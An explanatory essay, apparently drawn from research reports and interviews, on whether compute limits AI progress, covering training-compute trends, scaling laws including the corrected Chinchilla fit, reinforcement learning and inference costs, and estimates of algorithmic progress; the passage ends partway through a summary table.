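# Is compute what holds AI progress back, and would AGI be easy to build with enough of it?

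## What it means to say that compute limits AI

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build and run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using large amounts of data. Training and running a network consist almost entirely of arithmetic, so a developer with more or faster chips can train larger networks on more data, or try out more designs.

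Two claims about compute recur in forecasts of AI. The first is that compute, more than new ideas, data or researchers, determines how fast AI improves. The second is that once enough compute exists, building artificial general intelligence (AGI) may take fewer new ideas than people expect. AGI here means an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ. The survey in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses a stricter standard for human-level AI, which must be better than humans at every cognitive task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he has in mind a system that can learn any job, as a bright teenager might, but need not know every job at release. How easy AGI seems to build depends partly on which definition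 is used.

### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute in three ways. They use training compute to train one model, research compute for experiments and other development work, and inference compute to run a trained model each time somebody uses it.

Research compute is the least visible of these, and it is large. Before a developer commits months of chip time to a big training run, its staff test candidate methods at smaller scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such tests essential in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* because an error in the method would waste the whole run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. In 2024 a larger share went to research and training, and most of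 that was for experiments rather than final training runs. Over the same two years OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

Training compute has the best records. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold overall. Epoch's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for the annual rate. Developers ran more chips in parallel, trained for longer and bought better chips, but most of the growth came from higher spending. Training costs rise by 3.5x a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has improved by only 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5.2x, close to the growth in training compute. The supply of new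 chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

The largest training run in Epoch's summary was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A single H100, at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, would take about 16,000 years to do that much computation. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. These are only the largest known runs, because many developers do not publish their training compute and Epoch has to infer it. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch worked backwards from the model's benchmark scores and marked the result as low-precision. An estimate made that way cannot be used as evidence that compute explains benchmark scores.

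### Effective compute

Grok 4 also shows why raw FLOP are an incomplete measure. Transformer reports that, despite its scale, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that rival developers had made. Such improvements are part of algorithmic progress, which means changes in methods or data that give the same capability for less training compute. A well-known example is the transformer, a network design that replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018.

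To put methods and hardware on one scale, researchers ask by what factor training compute would have had to rise, with the old method, to match the effect of the new one. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is then a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, used the same idea in a forecasting exercise. It described the progress between two models as the factor by which compute would have had to grow to match the stronger one without algorithmic innovation. Researchers usually estimate this factor with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

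Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP this year and another with 4×10^26 FLOP next year, when better methods need only a third of the compute for the same result. Next year's model will perform as if the developer had spent 12×10^26 FLOP using this year's methods. Effective compute will have grown 12x, the product of 4x more training compute and 3x more efficient algorithms.

The twelvefold growth can sensibly be divided between compute and algorithms only on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. The base-10 logarithm of 12 is 1.079, the sum of 0.602 for the fourfold growth in compute and 0.477 for the threefold gain from algorithms. Compute therefore supplies 0.602/1.079, or 56%, of the growth, and algorithms supply 44%. With Epoch's figure of 5x a year instead of 4x, compute's share would be 59%. The threefold gain from algorithms is an assumption made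 for this example, and measured rates vary widely.

The two factors in the calculation are not fully independent. Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to be of this kind. Better hardware also helps people find better algorithms. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) pointed out that faster machines let researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time. Part of the 44% credited to algorithms in the example may therefore be indirectly due to compute.

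The term "effective compute" also has a second meaning, distinct from the product above. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI systems that do AI research, it means the amount of research work that a stock of chips can supply by running AI researchers at the current level of efficiency.

### Four meanings of "held back by compute"

People who say that compute holds AI back may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

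People who say compute limits AI may mean that growth in compute explains most of the gains so far. This claim about the past can be tested with accountings like the one above, and with experiments that run old methods on new budgets or new methods on old ones. An early accounting from 2013, which *Modeling Progress in AI* cites, covered several areas of computing and found that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, which leaves hardware with between half and two thirds of the total. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, tried a small experiment. He rebuilt a digit-recognition network from 1989 and updated it with 33 years of algorithmic ideas, which halved its error. Further gains required ten times more data and much longer training. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms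 all have to improve together and "no one of them is winning too much". His experiment shows how such a test would work, but one network that reads digits is weak evidence about today's systems.

A claim about the past also has to specify whether it concerns raw or effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes compute as its central input on the ground that few factors rival it in predictive power, but that compute is "duly adjusted for software improvements". Because this measure already includes algorithmic progress, it cannot show that chips mattered more than algorithms. Recent history is ambiguous too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", a method that trains a model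 to work through a problem at length before it answers. This new method steepened the trend, but it did so partly by using more inference compute on each answer.

Others mean that ten times more compute would now help more than ten times more researchers. This claim is about the value of adding more now, so it can be false even if compute explains all progress so far. Evidence for it would come from what developers do with extra money, from comparisons between well-supplied and poorly supplied developers, and, less reliably, from what researchers say. More than 500 AI researchers answered a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and Musser and Dunham's *Resource Democratization* reports that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* says that 52% would put hiring first if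 they had extra funds, while about a fifth would put compute first. Still, more than three quarters of those who had revised a project mentioned insufficient computing power. The survey covered a wide range of academic and industry researchers, and its results came out before the first known training run above 10^26 FLOP, so it is weak evidence about the handful of companies at the frontier. An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), found that 51.2% of participants expected unlimited compute to at least double the rate of progress. The two results are compatible because the 2019 survey did not ask participants to choose between more compute and more researchers.

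The strongest version of the claim is that nothing else can replace compute. In that case compute is a bottleneck, and a shortage of it keeps progress slow however much the other inputs grow. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), apply it to research compute and cognitive labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and with compute fixed, research output approaches a ceiling no matter how much labour is added.

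An invented example shows why this differs from the claim about ten times more researchers. Let research effort equal K^0.6 × L^0.4, where K is research compute and L is labour; here σ is exactly 1. Ten times the compute multiplies effort by 4.0, while ten times the labour multiplies it by only 2.5, so the extra compute helps more. Yet labour can still replace compute, since a laboratory that loses half its compute can keep its output by employing 2.8 times as many people. Suppose instead that every experiment needs one unit of compute and one hour of a researcher's time, and that researchers are scarce. More chips would then add nothing, even though researchers cannot replace chips at all. Settling σ would require data on how output responds when the ratio of compute to labour changes, and such data are scarce. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* offers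 another source of evidence, interviews in which researchers guessed how much faster ten years of progress could go and how efficiency gains might get round a compute bottleneck.

The claim also depends on which compute is supposed to be irreplaceable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a shortage of training compute from a shortage of compute for experiments, and includes neither in its model. A laboratory with too little compute for experiments is slow to discover good methods. It may also know a good method but lack the training compute to use it at scale.

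Lastly, people may mean that customers cannot get as much compute as they want. The evidence for this is outages, usage limits, waiting lists and rising prices. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, and attempts to free up capacity that accidentally made its programming tool Claude Code worse at least three times. Such a shortage shows that demand exceeds one company's supply. It implies little about research, except that a developer may move chips from experiments to paying users. It also does not mean that the world has run out of compute, since Epoch AI reckons that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories.

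### How the limiting factor can change

In a remark that Willison (2024) reproduces, Karpathy recalled that around 2011 algorithms seemed to be the main constraint. Had someone offered him a computer ten times bigger, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for". He changed his mind when he read the paper on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Gwern recounts in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and that many readers at the time thought the expense absurd. To Karpathy, it showed that a model of this type would improve at a wide range of practical tasks if it were simply made bigger, with better algorithms as a bonus. He said he would now know exactly what to do with a computer ten times bigger, and would then ask for more, but added that this might not last forever.

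So the value of extra compute depends on whether anyone has a method that can use it. Sutskever told Patel that people in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that computers are now so large that ideas are scarce again. He has a stake in this view, because his company, SSI, has raised far less money than its largest rivals. The disagreement is still real, though both men are relying on impressions rather than measurements.

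### Three meanings of "easy"

The claim that AGI would be easy to build can also mean different things, but it usually means that AGI needs few new ideas. Gwern, an independent writer, drew that lesson from GPT-3, arguing that problems people expected to require complicated designs vanish when simple networks become very large and train on very large datasets. Sutskever's main objection is that models still generalise much worse than people do, and that part of the gap is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example. If closing the gap takes a new principle of learning, larger networks and datasets alone will not be enough.

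"Easy" can also mean that building AGI would take little engineering. Karpathy told Patel that nanochat, his teaching program that covers every step in building a small ChatGPT-like system, is about 8,000 lines of code. He also said in that conversation that AGI was about a decade away, so he evidently does not think short code means the rest is simple. At the frontier, engineering also includes constructing data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, even if everyone already knows what to run in it.

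Saying that AGI would be easy to build can also mean that it would take little compute once the idea is known. AlexNet, the 2012 network that greatly improved image recognition, was trained on two graphics chips (GPUs). No single experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which Sutskever equates with about two of today's. Those amounts were enough to demonstrate an idea, but he grants that building the best possible system benefits from much more. If AGI turns out to need little compute, the world might already have far more hardware than the method requires when it is discovered, a situation known as a compute overhang.

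The claims about pace and ease are logically independent. In the table, "easy" means requiring few new ideas.

| | AGI needs few new ideas once compute is sufficient | AGI needs many new ideas even then |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute sets the pace of progress** | Known methods, slightly extended, lead to AGI, and developers are waiting for chips. | More chips bring steady gains in today's systems, but those gains stop short of AGI. |
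| **Something else sets the pace** | The hardware is already sufficient, and one or two missing ideas stand in the way. | Progress waits on a long series of discoveries, and extra chips do little to hasten them. |

Gwern's reading of GPT-3 belongs in the upper left cell. Sutskever's position is closer to the lower left. He treats ideas as the scarce input, and suspects the missing idea is a single principle of learning that people already use.

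## What extra training compute buys

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developer splits a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

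Scaling laws relate the loss to three quantities: the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the network (N), the number of tokens in the training data (D), and the training compute in FLOP (C). A simple approximation links them:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token by counting operations. For each token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Training a network with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9×10^23 FLOP.

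### How the scaling laws developed

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss followed power laws: multiplying the parameters, data or compute by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The shape of the network mattered much less, and a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger networks, with ten times as much compute going to about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data.

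Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gave different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well the shorter runs could do. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Since the gain came from dividing the same compute differently, it counts as algorithmic progress.

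The Chinchilla scaling law adds three sources of loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to its limited training. Extra compute can remove only these last two parts, which together are called the reducible loss. A, B and the exponents a and b are constants that researchers fit to training runs.

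### Ten times more compute

The published exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Suppose a developer has ten times more compute and wants the lowest possible loss. At the best split, the size term and the data term keep a fixed ratio to each other, so both must shrink by the same factor. If parameters grow by a factor n and data by a factor d, then

n × d = 10 and n^0.34 = d^0.28

The solution is n = 2.8 and d = 3.5. Each term shrinks by a factor of 2.8^0.34, or 1.42, so ten times as much compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. More generally, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which here is C^(−0.154). Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

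These exponents were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The original team had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are consistent with 20 tokens per parameter. With these exponents, ten times more compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times more compute.

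For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.974, made up of 1.817 for E (the irreducible loss), 0.081 for the size term and 0.075 for the data term. Ten times more compute lowers the reducible part by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, but lowers the total by less than 3%, to 1.921. An infinitely large network trained on the same data would still have a loss of about 1.892.

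Later work has mostly upheld the rule but not the exact formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts used to fit the law and found that its main results held despite sizable errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that a small neural network fits the Chinchilla data better than the formula does, but implies a similar division of compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that usually predicts unseen training runs more accurately, though its advantage nearly disappeared for the most distant predictions on one full dataset.

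The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers often deliberately train them on more data than the rule recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), over 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

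### From loss to ability

The loss is an average per token on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of less than 3% can have a large effect over a whole passage. A fall of 0.053 means that the model gives the right next token about 5% more probability on average. These gains multiply, so the model becomes about 200 times more likely to produce a 100-token passage correctly.

The average can also hide large changes in particular skills. Most tokens in ordinary text need only grammar and common phrases, while a few depend on something harder, such as finishing a calculation. If one token in 200 tests a certain skill, and a larger model raises the probability of getting such a token right from under 1% to 37%, the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, but the average falls by only 0.02. The corrected formula gives a similar difference between two real models, with losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974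 for Chinchilla. That is a difference of 1.3%, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

The loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, so it is a poor guide to which abilities the model will gain. The same fall in loss could come from a new skill or from slightly better guesses at names and dates. Theory offers little help so far. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, let alone how each skill depends on the loss. The step from loss to capability is therefore the weakest part of any argument that uses a scaling law to forecast what AI will be able to do.

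One way round the problem is to skip the loss and compare compute with test results directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. They assumed that

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. To connect capability with compute, they looked at Meta's Llama models, because the models within each Llama family differ in size but share the same methods and data. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 units. For comparison, GPT-5 was 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5.

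The S-shaped curve explains why steady progress can look sudden. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 5, a model 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 1%, and ten times more compute raises that to 4%, which most people would overlook. A model only 0.2 units below scores 27%, and the same tenfold increase raises that to 72%.

Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Their two fits together imply that ten times more training compute would make the horizon about four times longer. That figure is rough because the effect of compute differed between Llama families, and the range they found gives factors from about 3 to 5.5. Treating capability as one number also hides specialisation. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on programming, and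 worse on a test involving images, than their overall capability would predict.

### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses the same method on a different scale. The table below shows Epoch AI's scores for the smallest and largest models in three Llama families, and the compute ratios estimated using C ≈ 6ND.

| Family | Models compared | Growth in training compute | ECI scores | Points per tenfold compute |
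|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (2023) | 7B and 65B | about 13x | 96.0 and 109.7 | 12 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7B and 70B | 10x | 98.4 and 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8B and 405B | about 50x | 115.4 and 129.0 | 8 |

More compute helped in every model family. The lower figure for Llama 3.1 might mean that returns shrink at larger scales, but it could easily be noise. Epoch's 90% interval for the 8B model runs from 104 to 121, and that range alone is consistent with gains of about 4 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues saw the same drop and could not explain it.

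The link between compute and performance is less consistent across developers. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* shows that accuracy rises with pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but the trend is much noisier on another benchmark. On both benchmarks, recent models score higher than older ones that used the same compute.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models of the next two and a half years used less than three times as much training compute. OpenAI's o3, one of these models, scored 147 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 to 15 points, tripling it would add only 4 to 7. Extra training compute therefore accounts for at most about a third of the 21-point gain, and the rest must have come from better methods and data, or from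 the extra compute that o3 uses when it answers.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. GPT-4.5, an intermediate step released in February 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150, although it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to stay on the old trend.

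GPT-4.5's results do not support the idea that larger training runs had stopped improving models, although many people took this as proof that they had. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimated the benefit of extra pretraining from eight Llama 3 models released within eight months of each other, and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as that trend predicted or better. GPT-4.5's problem was competition from other models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Even a model that performs as well as predicted can be a bad purchase if a rival has found a cheaper way to get the results customers want.

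That cheaper way was post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to take about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found methods that made post-training much more productive, and tripling its budget now helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch estimates that the new methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, instead of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a developer could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

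According to Epoch, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and spare compute to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Post-training needs many experiments, which take more compute on a larger model, and suitable training data, which takes time to prepare. If Epoch is right, compute still limited GPT-5, but the shortage was in compute for research. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training together rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the whole effort behind GPT-5 probably used more compute than the effort behind GPT-4.5.

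Epoch expected the break to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pretraining compute. After that, tripling post-training compute would mean nearly tripling total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside OpenAI and relies on estimates of compute. The figures may also omit some compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

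### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The new post-training methods rely on reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This is how reasoning models learn to write out long chains of reasoning, so a developer or customer can use more inference compute by letting the model reason for longer.

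Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that extra compute gives poor returns in both reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. He starts from two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, which OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

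He checks this against later models. A chart covering the training of o1 and o3 shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Trained with about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's results using about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. The 10,000 is a round number; the scores on the original charts imply a factor of about 4,000, and those on the later chart about 7,000.

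Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more training, about one generation of GPT, takes about 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same gain would take about 1,000,000 times more RL. One reason for the gap is that pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, whereas in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

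The early gains were still cheap, because RL started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, increasing RL tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought other developers were close to it by November, and that RL might provide another jump or two before it became too expensive.

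That would leave inference, which a developer pays for every time somebody uses the model, as the main way to turn more compute into better results. Ord estimates that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, gained most of its advantage by using about 30 times more tokens. In an earlier version of the argument, *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he concludes that AI will progress more slowly than many people expect.

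### Will the cost of inference last?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often gives more for the money than extra RL, and that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. It disagrees about how long the inference costs last and how good the evidence on RL is.

Epoch points out that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch estimates that costs fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the 30-fold increase in Ord's example would disappear in one and a half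 to two years. Epoch warns that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Epoch objects that the evidence on RL consists of slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts. It also cites a study in which one RL method improved results more than twice as steeply as another, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. A small change in slope makes a huge difference to Ord's result. If the slope doubled, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL, not 10,000. Epoch thinks RL methods have probably improved considerably since o3. OpenAI had little reason to make them efficient while RL was such a small part of its costs.

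Epoch and Ord are partly answering different questions. Epoch measures the falling cost of a fixed level of performance, while Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching the next level. Each new ability can be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year later. Epoch's trend matters most to someone waiting to use AI for a particular job, while Ord's argument matters more to a developer trying to advance the frontier.

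However, rising costs at the frontier do not prove that Ord is right, because models are also taking on larger tasks, which need more compute. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point. Redwood estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If that is correct, inference costs are still far from making the newest abilities too expensive to use. How much more RL can achieve remains unclear, because developers rarely publish the training curves that would show it.

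## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of that depends on scale

Chinchilla outscored Gopher with the same training compute, and GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with probably less. Researchers express such improvements as compute-equivalent gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain separately at each level of compute. If an old method needs compute C to reach a certain score, then

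gain(C) = C / (compute the new method needs for the same score)

A method with a gain of 5 at 10^20 FLOP might have a gain of 5, 50, or less than 1 at 10^24 FLOP. Most published estimates rest on the assumption that the gain is the same at every scale. If it is not, some of the progress attributed to better algorithms is due to more compute.

### Two ways to estimate the gain

The more direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train one model with the old method and another with the new one, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss or test score. Only the method changes, so it explains the difference in compute. In one version of this experiment, called an ablation, researchers start from a modern model and remove one improvement at a time. Few people can afford to repeat a frontier training run with outdated methods, so these experiments use small models.

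The other way is to record the training compute, benchmark score and release date of models already released. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how researchers turn these records into a rate of algorithmic progress. Some pick a score and track how the least compute used to reach it has fallen over the years. Others fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its compute and release date. Both approaches lack data, because developers often keep their compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

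In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as Gundlach and colleagues recount. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later used a statistical model to attribute roughly 45% of the progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

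The standard reference for language models is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain in efficiency of nearly 3x a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the period at about 22,000x. Raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the same period, so algorithms supplied a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

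The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year on updated data, according to Epoch AI. The formula also treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Parker Whitfill, an economist, showed that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also had the most compute, the formula would attribute some of the effect of their skill to compute and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. If the most efficient developers used less compute, it would overestimate that rate. Correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

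### Estimates from recent models

Ho and colleagues made a new estimate in December 2025 from the capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit a model gets from compute, and b covers everything else about its methods and data, so algorithmic progress is a rise in b. To separate the two, they took k from their comparisons within Llama families, where it averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from hardware, a developer would have to raise ln(training compute) by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means multiplying training compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

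The estimate of k differs between the three Llama families, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to it. The rate is 5x a year based on the original Llama models, 4x based on Llama 2 and 20x based on Llama 3.1. A low k means that extra compute did little to improve the models, so the formula attributes more of the overall progress to algorithms. Across the confidence intervals for all three families, the rate could be anywhere from 1x to 50x a year.

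Other analyses of the same data give different rates. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, the rate fell to 2.7x, though this method overstates the effect of compute because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20x. They also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found rates from 2x to 400x depending on the level of capability.

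The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives an even higher figure in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores, MIRI tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach that score and fitted a line to its decline. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16x a year. A weighted average of the lines, with weights MIRI chose by judgement, gave 57x, which the paper rounds to 60x.

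The individual lines vary so much that the average means little. At an index score of 50, the compute requirement fell about 2x a year. At a score of 45, it fell about 30,000x a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that line lowers the weighted average from 57x to about 25x. The median is the better summary because it does not depend on such extremes. MIRI itself expects a fall of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

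Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two models drove the result, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute. MIRI repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x. Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong but still thought the estimate was too high. He agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress, and the two sides ended up with similar forecasts. Shah expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold in a year, and MIRI considered that quite likely.

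| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | not stated |
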